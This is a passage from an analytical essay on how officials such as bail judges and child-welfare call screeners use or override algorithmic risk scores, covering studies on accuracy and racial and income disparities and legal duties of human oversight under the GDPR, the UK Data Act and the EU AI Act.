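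It would also be hard to pick out the better judges in advance. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so that could be chance. They warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on. Their "high-skill" group includes any judge with less than a 90 per cent probability of doing worse than the tool. Some of its members therefore probably did worse, although the group as a whole beat the tool by 1.5 points.

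### When Allegheny's software showed the wrong scores

The other study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, uses a fault in the first version of Allegheny's tool to examine whether call screeners followed wrong scores. The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none.

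The longer, later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate. The researchers recalculated the score for each report and compared it with the score displayed to the screener. The two matched in 22 per cent of reports. The displayed score was too low in 53 per cent and too high in 24 per cent, though most errors were small.

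Some of the mismatches were not really errors. The person named as the perpetrator can change as a case develops, so the recalculated score sometimes includes facts that nobody knew when the call came in.

The larger errors mattered most when they affected the mandatory flag, an early form of the high-risk default. A screener could override this flag only with a supervisor's approval.

| | Screener saw a flag | Screener saw no flag |
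|---|---|---|
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for one | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the reports that should have had a flag lacked one. Screeners investigated roughly 77 per cent of these 1,958 families, about the same share as of the 891 whose flags appeared. If they had followed the display blindly, they would have investigated a much smaller share of the families whose flags were missing.

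When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 70 per cent higher than for reports with the same recalculated score and a correct display. A low score should, if anything, discourage investigation, so the fault probably did not affect families at random. After an investigation, the county was also more likely to offer services to the families whose scores were too low, or to reopen an earlier case, which suggests they were in more trouble than their recalculated scores indicated. Screeners must have learned of this trouble from something other than the score.

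This is good evidence that screeners did not blindly follow the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. A screener who read the file, listened to the caller and paid little attention to the score would have made the same decisions. Many of the unflagged families still had fairly high scores on the screen, so investigating them did not always mean going against the tool.

It is also unclear how much the tool changed decisions. For reports whose recalculated score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 65 per cent before the tool to 77 per cent afterwards. The rise was no larger where screeners could see the flag, which suggests that the flag didn't cause it. The researchers suggest that the high scores screeners could still see may have been enough to cause the rise, or that the tool had led screeners to pay more attention to families' histories in general.

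When a flag was missing, the tool also made no recommendation, so screeners could investigate those 1,958 families without overriding anything or asking a supervisor's permission. Flags shown by mistake are a harder test, but there were only 41. The odds of an investigation in those cases were about two and a half times as high as for similar reports with no flag and a correct score, though the difference did not meet the study's strict standard for statistical significance. Once investigated, these families also seemed less likely than similar ones to need services. So screeners may well have deferred to the tool in the one situation where its recommendation was wrong and disagreeing took extra effort.

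The paper's 2020 abstract reports that people were less likely to follow wrong scores "even when overriding the recommendation requires supervisory approval". The later version, which uses a more careful statistical analysis, instead describes a slight tendency towards automation bias when a flag was present. The later wording is safer because there were only 41 cases.

### Why the two results can both be right

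The bail study tests whether officials can improve on a tool that is working properly, and the Allegheny study tests whether they can cope with one that is broken. An official might be able to do the second but not the first. A bail judge who saw a low score beside a long list of earlier arrests would probably realise that something had gone wrong, but she might not improve on a correctly calculated score by considering that the defendant has no telephone.

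The screeners and the bail judges also had different information. Allegheny's screeners could open the county's records and see the family history that the software had turned into zeros. They had also heard the caller's account, which the first version of the tool did not use. The bail judges had little beyond a report, and the tool had already counted the most useful facts in it. They usually decided before hearing from the defendant. The few extra facts they had seem to have misled many of them.

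Working conditions may have mattered too. A screener spends about half an hour on a call and often discusses it with a supervisor, while a bail judge decides alone and quickly. Many screeners had also learned to read a family's file before the tool existed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that staff hired later might be less able to correct the tool's mistakes, and Allegheny's newer screeners did follow the score more closely than senior ones. Nobody has tested which of these conditions matters.

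Feedback is a less promising explanation because neither group got much of it. Screeners did not normally learn what happened to a family. Bail judges sometimes saw a released defendant come back after a new arrest, but a colleague had usually released that defendant. The judges therefore saw vivid failures without learning how often their own decisions went wrong, which may help explain why some of them overreacted.

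Finally, the two studies define a correct decision differently. The bail study compared judges with the tool by what defendants later did. The Allegheny study counted an investigation as worthwhile if it led to services or a reopened case, both of which the screeners' own agency decides. Nobody knows what happened to the families whose reports screeners closed. By the bail study's stricter standard, Allegheny's screeners might also have done worse than a correctly working tool. The best evidence that child-protection workers can match such a tool comes from Larimer County, and it depends on assumptions about what the algorithm would have done alone.

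### The same official may override more or less often

Most of this research treats each official's tendency to override as fixed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* proposes that it also depends on circumstances. In the paper's models, a judge is more likely to follow a tool when she sees its advice in more of her cases. She is less likely to follow it after seeing it make mistakes, or after many high-risk warnings, because she can act on only a limited number of them.

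Suppose a judge who has never used the tool would defer to it in 20 per cent of disagreements, and that this share rises by 4 percentage points for every 10 per cent of her cases in which she sees a score. In a trial that shows her the score in half of her cases, she defers in 40 per cent of disagreements. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, she defers in 60 per cent, so the trial understated the effect of adopting it. If frequent high-risk warnings instead tire her and she defers less often, the trial will overstate the effect.

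These are assumptions, which the paper explores in simulations based on the Dane County trial, where only one judge took part. It does not include observations of any judge changing in these ways. But there is direct evidence that factors other than knowledge of the case affect overrides. The less skilled bail judges detained more people after hearing about a stranger's violent crime. Albright found that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the law attached a recommendation to risk levels that most of them already used. The judges in both places knew no more than before about the defendant in front of them, so a change in how often officials override does not by itself show that they know more or less.

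### What an agency can learn from its override log

An agency that logs overrides can see how often they happen, in which direction, at which scores and by whom. In the bail city, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. That suggests the judges and the tool's designers disagree about how much risk justifies jail, and the city could discuss that disagreement openly. A log can also show that overrides jump after a notorious crime, or that one office overrides the tool five times as often as another.

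Ranking officials by how often they override the tool would be a mistake, because the better and worse bail judges overrode it at about the same rate. Ordering everyone to override less would have restrained the judges who improved on the tool along with those who made things worse.

Adding outcomes to the log is of limited help. When a judge detains somebody against the tool's advice, we can't observe what that person would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. We can observe the outcome when she releases somebody against the tool's advice, but a judge with an average caseload in the bail study would have had only about 50 such releases. If a quarter of them ended in misconduct, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

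Comparing the people for whom officials overrode the tool with everybody else can also mislead. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 determines how closely officers are advised to supervise somebody after prison. Among 8,352 people with scores near the boundaries between supervision levels, 55 per cent of those whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended were arrested again within three years, compared with 62 per cent of those for whom officers followed the recommendation. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers conclude that stricter overrides cut reoffending by 5 to 8 percentage points.

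Assamidanov and Powell's evidence does not show that stricter supervision reduced arrests. They write that the state assigned officers to parolees at random, but their main analysis does not use that assignment. It compares people whom officers chose to supervise more strictly with people whom they did not, and the two groups already differed. Those under stricter supervision were slightly older and had more convictions for violence but about a third fewer drug arrests. The researchers argue that officers picked riskier people, so the true benefit must be even larger. But officers may have picked people whose next crime would be more serious, rather than people who were more likely to commit one. In that case, the difference in arrests could have appeared even if the extra supervision did nothing.

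If officers really did receive cases at random, the state could use the same records to compare all parolees assigned to officers who often choose stricter supervision with all those assigned to officers who rarely do. The two groups should be alike at the start, so a lasting difference in arrests would have to come from something the officers did, though not necessarily from the overrides.

A log of overrides would be much more useful if it included the reasons for them. Suppose two Allegheny supervisors each close a report that the tool has flagged. One has noticed that the jail record in the data belongs to another man with the same name, and the other thinks the county investigates too many families. If the log left out their reasons, the two entries would be identical, and the county wouldn't know to correct its data in the first case or to talk to the second supervisor about how much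 risk justifies an investigation.

Angelova and colleagues could test one kind of recorded reason against what happened later because pretrial officers had written down aggravating factors. If "no telephone" had been a common written reason for detaining people, the court could have found out that it was a poor one. Officials may write down a respectable reason instead of their real one, but the agency would still learn whether the respectable reason is a good one.

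Written reasons for overrides might also have exposed the fault in Allegheny's scores sooner, if several screeners had noted that a score seemed to leave out a family's earlier reports. But a log limited to formal overrides would have missed most of the problem, because a screener who investigated one of the 1,958 families with a missing flag had no recommendation to override and so nothing to explain. To find such errors, the county would have to let screeners report any score that looks wrong, whatever they decide about the family.

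## Whether the effects differ by race and income

An advisory risk score can widen a gap between groups in two ways. Scores may be higher for one group, or officials may respond differently to the same score depending on whom it describes. Officials may follow a tool more readily for some people than for others even if they make better decisions overall than the tool would alone.

The second way is for officials to follow the tool more often for one group than for another. Suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 families who rent their homes and 1,000 who own them, and children in the two groups are equally at risk. The tool flags 200 families in each group, but screeners follow 180 of the flags for renters and only 100 for owners, perhaps through selective adherence.

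| | Renters | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Families investigated before the tool | 240 | 240 |
| Families the tool flags | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged families investigated | 180 | 100 |
| Other families investigated | 160 | 160 |
| Families investigated with the tool | 340 | 260 |

The county used to investigate the two groups at the same rate, but its rate for renters is now 8 percentage points higher. An auditor who examined only the scores would not find this difference.

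### Uneven use by Kentucky's judges

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, examined race and judges' responses to risk scores in Kentucky. In a March 2024 draft of her later study of the state's bail recommendations, Albright reports that Black defendants gained less from a recommendation of release without money bail than white defendants with identical risk scores. The recommendation therefore widened the racial gap among people with the same score.

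The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. This can open a gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, two judges might each see 100 low-risk defendants and release 30 per cent of them without money bail. The first judge sees 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and the second sees 50 of each. If the first judge releases 60 per cent of both groups after the law changes and the second still releases 30 per cent of both, 49 per cent of white defendants overall are released without money bail, compared with 35 per cent of Black defendants.

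To narrow a gap of this kind, the state would have to persuade the second judge to follow the recommendation more often, or find out why she doesn't. Training judges not to treat Black defendants more harshly would not help. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from a recommendation. This explanation is tentative because those places probably differ in other ways, such as caseloads and local crime.

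Albright's result is compatible with Megan Stevenson's, which did not show an effect on racial disparities in detention. Differences between places seem to account for most of the gap that Albright found, and Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends removes those differences. The two studies also measured different outcomes, detention in Stevenson's and money bail in Albright's.

### Poverty as a risk factor

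Kentucky's score also counted some signs of poverty directly. Defendants received two points if they lacked a verified local address or had lived in the area for less than a year, and another point if they had no verified means of support. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist.

Two people might each have a pending case (seven points), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (two) and a past failure to appear in court (two). If one has a settled home and a job, that person scores 11, and the law recommends release without money bail. The other has neither and scores 14, just enough to lose the recommendation. The judge is then more likely to require money bail from the poorer person. The questions about housing and work may still help to predict missed hearings, because a court can't easily send a reminder to somebody without an address.

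Judges may also respond to the same score differently depending on a defendant's wealth. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan tested this in a 2020 experiment in which judges sentenced poorer and richer defendants in hypothetical cases. According to Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, their work suggests that risk scores may make incarceration more likely for relatively poor defendants. A judge might, for example, sympathize with a defendant for being unemployed, but see unemployment as a sign of danger once it raises the defendant's score. But judges in Virginia remained lenient towards young people with high scores, so scores don't always displace sympathy. The size of the effect could also be different in court, where judges meet the defendant and hear from lawyers.

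### The dispute over Allegheny's tool

Allegheny's tool does not use race to calculate a score, but it draws on records that public agencies keep mostly about poor people. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, told the Associated Press that people involved with public systems will get higher scores than, for example, white middle-class families. The county dropped public-benefit records from the model, and in 2022 it was considering adding private insurance records, which would provide more information about better-off families.

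The news agency's report in April 2022 made the tool's racial effects a public controversy. It described research from Carnegie Mellon University, apparently *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). From August 2016 to May 2018, the tool's scores flagged 32.5 per cent of Black children reported for neglect for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 per cent of white children. The researchers found that workers used their discretion to reduce this disparity, and that the county investigated about the same percentage of Black families as before it had the tool.

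Another study, which the Associated Press also described, estimated the effect of letting the tool's scores alone determine which reports were investigated, with about as many investigations as the workers chose. Two-thirds of the Black children would have been investigated, compared with about half of all the others.

Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, dismissed the Carnegie Mellon research as a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the tool. She was right that the county never let the tool decide alone. But comparing workers' decisions with the tool's alone still shows what their discretion contributed and what another agency might risk by automating the decision. It can't show whether Allegheny was fairer with the tool than without it, which would require a comparison with screeners' decisions before August 2016.

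### Screening before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated reports involving a Black child 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving a white child but no Black child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and children, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and shrank by 3.1 points.

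The gap was about 11 points when workers decided alone and 8 when they used the tool. The other study's estimate implies a gap of about 17 if the tool had decided alone. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different samples and define the groups differently. Still, it may seem odd that the tool could help workers reduce their gap when it would have produced a larger one by itself.

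The high-risk default is one possible explanation, because it leads screeners to treat flagged families more alike. Suppose the tool flags 30 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 white families. Without the flags, screeners would investigate 24 of those 30 Black families and 12 of those 20 white families, plus 28 of the remaining families in each group, for totals of 52 and 40. If the default leads them to investigate 80 per cent of flagged families in both groups, the totals become 52 and 44. The gap falls from 12 points to 8 even though the tool flags more Black families.

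The results fit this explanation. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap had been 9.2 points and fell by 6.0 points. Among 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 reports both before and after the tool arrived, individual racial gaps became more alike. The researchers warn that a tool that supplied a score without a default might not have the same effect.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps its existence. The quarterly figures are noisy, and the overall gap narrowed in the year the tool was introduced but then widened again, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. When the Associated Press asked about race in 2022, the county supplied an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers that found "no statistically significant effect" on the screening gap. Two of those developers are among the three researchers who now report a significant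 effect. The Associated Press did not describe the earlier analysis's method, so it is unclear whether the later result reflects more data, a better analysis or a choice among several reasonable analyses.

### Removals from home

Before the tool, a neglect report involving a Black child was 3.7 percentage points more likely to be followed by a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.9 points. Using abuse reports as a control group, they estimate a cut of 1.7 points, about half the original gap, but this result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The published article gives no separate estimate for whether the county opened a case for services after an investigation.

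These reductions are large for a tool that affects only screening. About 9 per cent of investigated neglect reports led to a removal within three months. At that rate, narrowing the screening gap by 3.3 points would narrow the removal gap by about 0.3 points, roughly a sixth of the estimated reduction. To produce the full reduction, the tool must have greatly changed which families screeners chose for investigation, for example by leading them to choose white families in which a removal was likely. The researchers find signs of this, especially among high-risk reports.

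Another possible cause is the opioid crisis, which mainly affected white communities. If it led courts to remove more white children, the gap would have narrowed without the tool. The researchers adjusted for whether a report mentioned drugs or alcohol, but that does not account for such reports becoming more serious. Comparing neglect reports with abuse reports does little to rule this out, because 21.5 per cent of neglect reports concerned a carer's substance abuse and only 3.5 per cent of abuse reports did.

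In Michigan, Baron, Doyle and colleagues compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They found that reports about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care, but attributed at most 19 per cent of this disparity to call screeners. If Allegheny were similar, even perfectly equal screening would leave most of the disparity in place. However, the Michigan and Allegheny studies measure disparity differently, and Allegheny's screeners may have contributed more to it.

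The Larimer County trial adds only weak evidence. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a 2022 version of the study found that the score reduced racial disparities in contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children. But Black children made up a small share of the trial, with fewer than 200 divided between two groups.

### Confirmed maltreatment in 121 counties

Eiermann studied a later decision, using about a million reports from 121 counties in eight states. Caseworkers there used risk tools during investigations, when deciding whether to confirm that a child had been maltreated. A confirmation can lead to anything from family counselling to the permanent loss of parental rights. The most common tool predicts whether the agency will confirm maltreatment again within a year, and a predicted chance above 50 per cent usually leads to a second review by a supervisor.

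He matched investigations from the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. As a check, he left out the two months on either side of the adoption date, when caseworkers might have been using the tool inconsistently. In another check, he pretended that each county had adopted its tool a year earlier, which should have produced no effect. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of investigations that ended in a confirmation. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

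| Children | Main estimate | Months near adoption left out | False adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.8* | −0.8* | +0.2 |
| White | −0.5 | +1.0* | −0.3 |
| Black | −0.8* | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.2* | −1.2* | +1.3* |

Eiermann concludes that the tools reduced confirmations among Black and Hispanic children, which counts against the fear that such tools always worsen racial disparities. The evidence that they narrowed the gaps is weaker. In the main estimate, confirmations fell only 0.3 points more for Black children than for white children. That difference is well within the margin of error and disappears when the months near adoption are left out. Confirmations among Hispanic children had risen by 1.3 points in the year before adoption, so the later fall may be partly a return to normal.

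The results by predicted risk suggest that poorer families may have fared worse. Confirmations rose by 2.1 points among the tenth of children with the highest predicted risk, and these children were 1.4 times as likely as the average investigated child to come from a family receiving public assistance. Eiermann infers that the tools increased state intervention among poor families. That is plausible, but many high-risk children came from families not receiving assistance, and the increase could have been concentrated among those children.

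He also approximated the risk groups himself, because the companies that sell the tools do not release their scores. If the ten groups were of similar size, their separate estimates would average to a small rise in confirmations, but his overall estimate is a fall. The figures need not agree exactly, because he matched cases separately within each group, but a difference in direction suggests that the results depend heavily on the matching.

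The effects varied between counties, and poverty, population and caseworkers' workload did not explain why. Eiermann thinks how each county uses the score may matter more, as local use seems to have mattered among Kentucky's judges. He found no evidence that the tools reduced later confirmations of maltreatment, and he cites a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues that found no effect on families' repeated contact with the agency.

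### Whether a narrower gap is fairer

When confirmations fall for a group, caseworkers may be making fewer false findings against parents or missing more children in danger, and which of these happened can't be determined from Eiermann's data. A narrower gap in investigations is also ambiguous. In the example of the high-risk default, the gap shrank because screeners investigated four more white families. The tool corrected a failure to protect those four children if they were in danger, but if they were safe, the county made its treatment of the two groups more equal by investigating four more families unnecessarily.

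Rittenhouse and colleagues try to settle this by counting mistakes. They treat a closed report as a missed danger if a court removed a child within the next six months, and an investigation as needless if it confirmed none of the allegations. Both kinds of mistake became less common for both groups:

| Share of neglect reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Missed danger, white children | 1.5% | 1.2% |
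| Missed danger, Black children | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Needless investigation, white children | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Needless investigation, Black children | 24.8% | 20.2% |

This is better evidence of improvement than the narrower gap, but whether the county became more equal depends on which mistakes one counts. Screeners had missed danger about twice as often in reports involving Black children, and afterwards they missed it 2.3 times as often. Someone who cares most about protecting Black children could reasonably say that the county became less equal, even though all the children became safer. The racial gap in needless intrusion narrowed from 3.1 points to 2.4, so people more concerned about that could say the county became more equal.

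The count is also reliable only if courts remove children only when they have been maltreated, which the researchers acknowledge may not always be so. Suppose two white and two Black children in closed cases are in real danger, but courts remove two white children and three Black ones. The records will show one more missed case among Black families, and a county that responds by investigating more of them will appear to be correcting a mistake. The same problem affects the researchers' estimate that the screening gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7 among children with equal potential for future maltreatment, because they measure that potential by placement in foster care.

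Equal rates of investigation would not necessarily be fair either. The researchers review evidence that poverty causes some maltreatment, so a group with more poor families may include more children in danger. A county that decided to investigate when the chance of serious injury was above 5 per cent could check whether screeners applied that threshold equally to Black and white families, and to poor and better-off ones. If they did, a higher rate of investigation in one group might mean only that more of its families were above the threshold. The check would not show whether those families needed an investigation or money.

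Parents can't make this check themselves because Allegheny does not tell families their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents there, told the Associated Press that a judge had once demanded a family's score and the county had resisted. Dalton worries that disclosure would discourage people from seeking services they need. Larimer County planned to share scores with families if it kept its tool, and Douglas County said it would do so on request. But a mother who learned that her family had scored 16 still couldn't tell whether screeners had treated her family differently unless she knew how they had treated other families with the same score.

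## Whether a legal duty of human oversight makes anyone answerable

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require a person to stay in charge. Many laws give the person affected special protection if the decision is attributed to a computer, but much less if it is attributed to an official advised by one. An agency that uses an advisory risk score therefore has a reason to stress that its staff make the decisions.

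### When the score counts as the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. In practice this is a ban with exceptions. A public authority can make such decisions if a law authorises them and lets the person give their side, challenge the result and have a human intervene. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

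In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an official at the end of the process. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

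The CJEU did not accept that division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise OQ could have been left without an explanation. The company would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

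In a 2025 case, a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court added that the explanation must show how the company actually used the customer's data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

The court has not settled whether this reasoning covers a score that a public agency calculates for its own staff. The gap is smaller there, because one body holds both the score and the explanation. But it would be odd if a decisive score counted as a decision only when an outside company supplied it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly, so that a decision may count as automated even if an official had full power to make it, provided the score determined the outcome.

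To apply this test, a court has to find out how strongly officials draw on a score. "Almost all cases" is poor evidence of this because it is an agreement rate. Like the 95 per cent for Spain's police, it includes decisions that would have been the same without the score. Lenders with little other information probably depend on the score, but a child-protection team with a long file may not. A court could tell whether a decision-maker depends on a score only by comparing decisions made with and without it.

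The test also gives agencies a questionable incentive to reject more flags. An office whose staff reject one flag in five looks less dependent on its software than one whose staff reject one in fifty, even if the first office's overrides are careless and the second's are well judged.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, a term that covers risk scores. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about it.

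In 2020 guidance, the country's data-protection regulator had already tried to describe meaningful human involvement. It expected reviewers to have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh the recommendation against other factors rather than apply it routinely (quoted in Ben Green, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, 2021).

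That requires more than a signature, but some cases are still hard to judge. A caseworker who reviews 40 flagged claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, while one who reviews 400 has 72 seconds. Both have the authority to reject a flag, and the second may also have the competence. Whether her involvement is meaningful depends on how much a person can check in 72 seconds, and the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

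The Act also generally allows solely automated decisions with serious effects, which the old rule banned unless an exception applied. Tighter limits apply where the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

These safeguards do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved. A claimant can therefore use the Act to demand that a person review the decision if a computer stopped her benefit, but she has to rely on the ordinary appeal if a caseworker stopped it on the computer's advice. The ordinary appeal does not necessarily leave her worse off, since a tribunal can replace the decision with its own. But the tribunal will ask whether she was entitled to the money, and has no particular reason to ask why the software picked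 her out or how many other people it wrongly picked out for the same reason.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because its duties cover tools that advise as well as tools that decide. The duties apply to listed high-risk uses, including judging who is eligible for public benefits and, in policing, assessing who may become a victim of crime, as VioGén does. The list does not name child-protection screening, and a simple points checklist like Kentucky's may not count as AI.

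Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that named a cognitive bias. They doubt that the duty to make staff aware of this bias falls on the right organisation. A developer controls the screen and the instructions, so it can add a warning not to trust the score too much. But automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness and training, which the agency controls. If the agency doubles each officer's caseload, officers will have half as long to act on the warning.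 Laux and Ruschemeier argue that agencies share the duty, but the Act's text does not state this outright.

A breach would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show that the official relied too heavily on the machine. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which few litigants could afford. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at records of how quickly officials approved each result. An officer who accepted 60 scores in an hour would need to explain that pace, but as with the 72-second review, speed alone doesn't show that any particular score was wrong.

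Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about an exemption that lets developers judge for themselves that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a finished human assessment without proper review. A tool could escape the rules because it merely supports an official, even though automation bias arises when officials rely on such support. The gap is smaller for risk scores, because the Act's exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

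None of these high-risk duties binds an agency yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply.

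A breach may also go unpunished. Regulators can fine developers heavily, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

### Why require an official at all

A duty of human oversight can be worthwhile even if officials predict worse than the software. A parent can tell an investigator that the jail record in the file belongs to somebody else, and the investigator can check. When a fault hid many of Allegheny's high-risk flags, screeners investigated most of the affected families anyway. An official who improves on the score in only one case in a hundred, by catching a gross error, may be worth employing, depending on how many good scores he wrongly overrides.

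The duty also protects human review when budgets are cut. Without it, an agency short of staff could let the score decide and call the change an efficiency. If Allegheny had done that, by one estimate it would have opened investigations for two-thirds of the Black children reported to it.

American courts have relied on similar reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The company kept its method secret, so Loomis could check the answers that went into the score but not how the software had combined them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS so long as it did not determine the sentence. The court required judges to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence, and it required the report containing the score to include written warnings about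 the score's limits.

The requirement to explain goes further than anything in Article 14, but it is easy to satisfy. A judge who planned to give four years but gives six after seeing a high score can usually find something in the criminal record that supports six. The explanation may be sound, but neither the defendant nor a higher court could learn from it that the score added two years.

### Green's objection

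Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by computer, some require that an official keep the final say, and others require the official's contribution to be meaningful. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and giving them an explanation or the power to override it does not reliably help.

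He adds that oversight duties can do harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty tool. When critics object that a score is biased or inaccurate, the agency replies that a human makes the decision. In *Loomis*, the court accepted the use of COMPAS in large part because judges kept their discretion, but it didn't ask for evidence that judges who saw a score and some warnings would use it well.

Saying that the tool only advises and a person decides also moves blame down the organisation. If a database fault gives a family a score of 5, a screener closes the report and a child is badly hurt, the developer can point out that the tool only advises, and the county can point out that the screener had the final say. If the child is hurt after a correct score of 19, and the screener closed the report because of what the caller told her, she gets the blame for ignoring the tool. In both cases somebody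 else chose what the model predicts, how many calls she takes in a day and whether to test the software. In line with Green's concern, the Americans whom Ozer and colleagues surveyed blamed a judge no less for a bad decision when an algorithm had recommended it.

Field studies published since Green wrote only partly support his claim about competence. As he would expect, most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool. But the teams in Larimer County, who had more information and time, seem to have done at least as well with the score as it would have done alone. It is therefore a mistake for a law to assume either that every official can oversee a tool or that none can.

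His point about blame is harder to rebut because it holds even for good officials. An excellent screener can notice that one family's score is wrong, but she can't make the model forecast injury instead of foster placement, or decide for the whole county how much risk justifies a visit. If the law makes her the safeguard against those choices, she becomes answerable for decisions she didn't make.

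Still, abolishing the screener's duty would not make the agency answerable either. A county can require a screener to explain what she did with a score and its managers to explain why they bought the scoring tool. The danger Green describes arises when the screener's duty replaces the managers' duty.

### Proof before use

Green would move the main burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all for that kind of decision and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification and evidence through a democratic process.

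An agency may need to use a tool in its own office to prove that it works there. It could do this in a limited trial, though the trial may not produce a clear answer. Even the result of Larimer's trial barely reached statistical significance. A small county might never gather enough cases to prove an effect on children's safety, so a strict rule requiring proof would forbid it to use even a good tool. Such a rule would also hold tools to a higher standard than screeners deciding without a score, since nobody has proved that those screeners keep children safe.

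Evidence about oversight itself is much easier to get. An agency could attach scores to old files and deliberately make some of the scores wrong. If 50 workers each read 20 files, four of them with wrong scores, there would be 200 planted errors. If the workers caught 120 of these, or 60 per cent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because some workers are better than others. The test would also show how often workers rejected correct scores. It would put no family at risk. Workers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual, so a poor result would be especially strong evidence that they miss errors in their ordinary work.

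Public approval is a weaker check than proof that a tool works, because a council can approve a bad tool, particularly when most of its voters don't expect a caseworker to visit them. But a vote does create a record of who chose the tool and what they claimed it would do, so a parent or journalist can compare those claims with the results.

### Tools that only set priorities

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used predictive models since 2018. According to Defector, an American news site that is sharply critical of the agency, the agency began with one score for the risk of severe harm and now has six algorithms. The original model uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. City law requires yearly disclosures, but these do not explain in detail what data the models were trained on or how caseworkers use the models. The agency reportedly argues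 that public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only prioritise cases for staff to review and make no final decisions.

If that is the agency's argument, it goes further than claiming that the software advises and staff decide. The claim is that the software advises only on which cases to look at, not on their outcome. But where an agency looks affects what it finds. Suppose senior staff can re-examine 500 of 5,000 open cases, and the second look leads the agency to take an extra 4 per cent of those 500 to court. About 20 more families then go to court, although the model decided nothing about them, and a different ranking would have led to court for a different 20.

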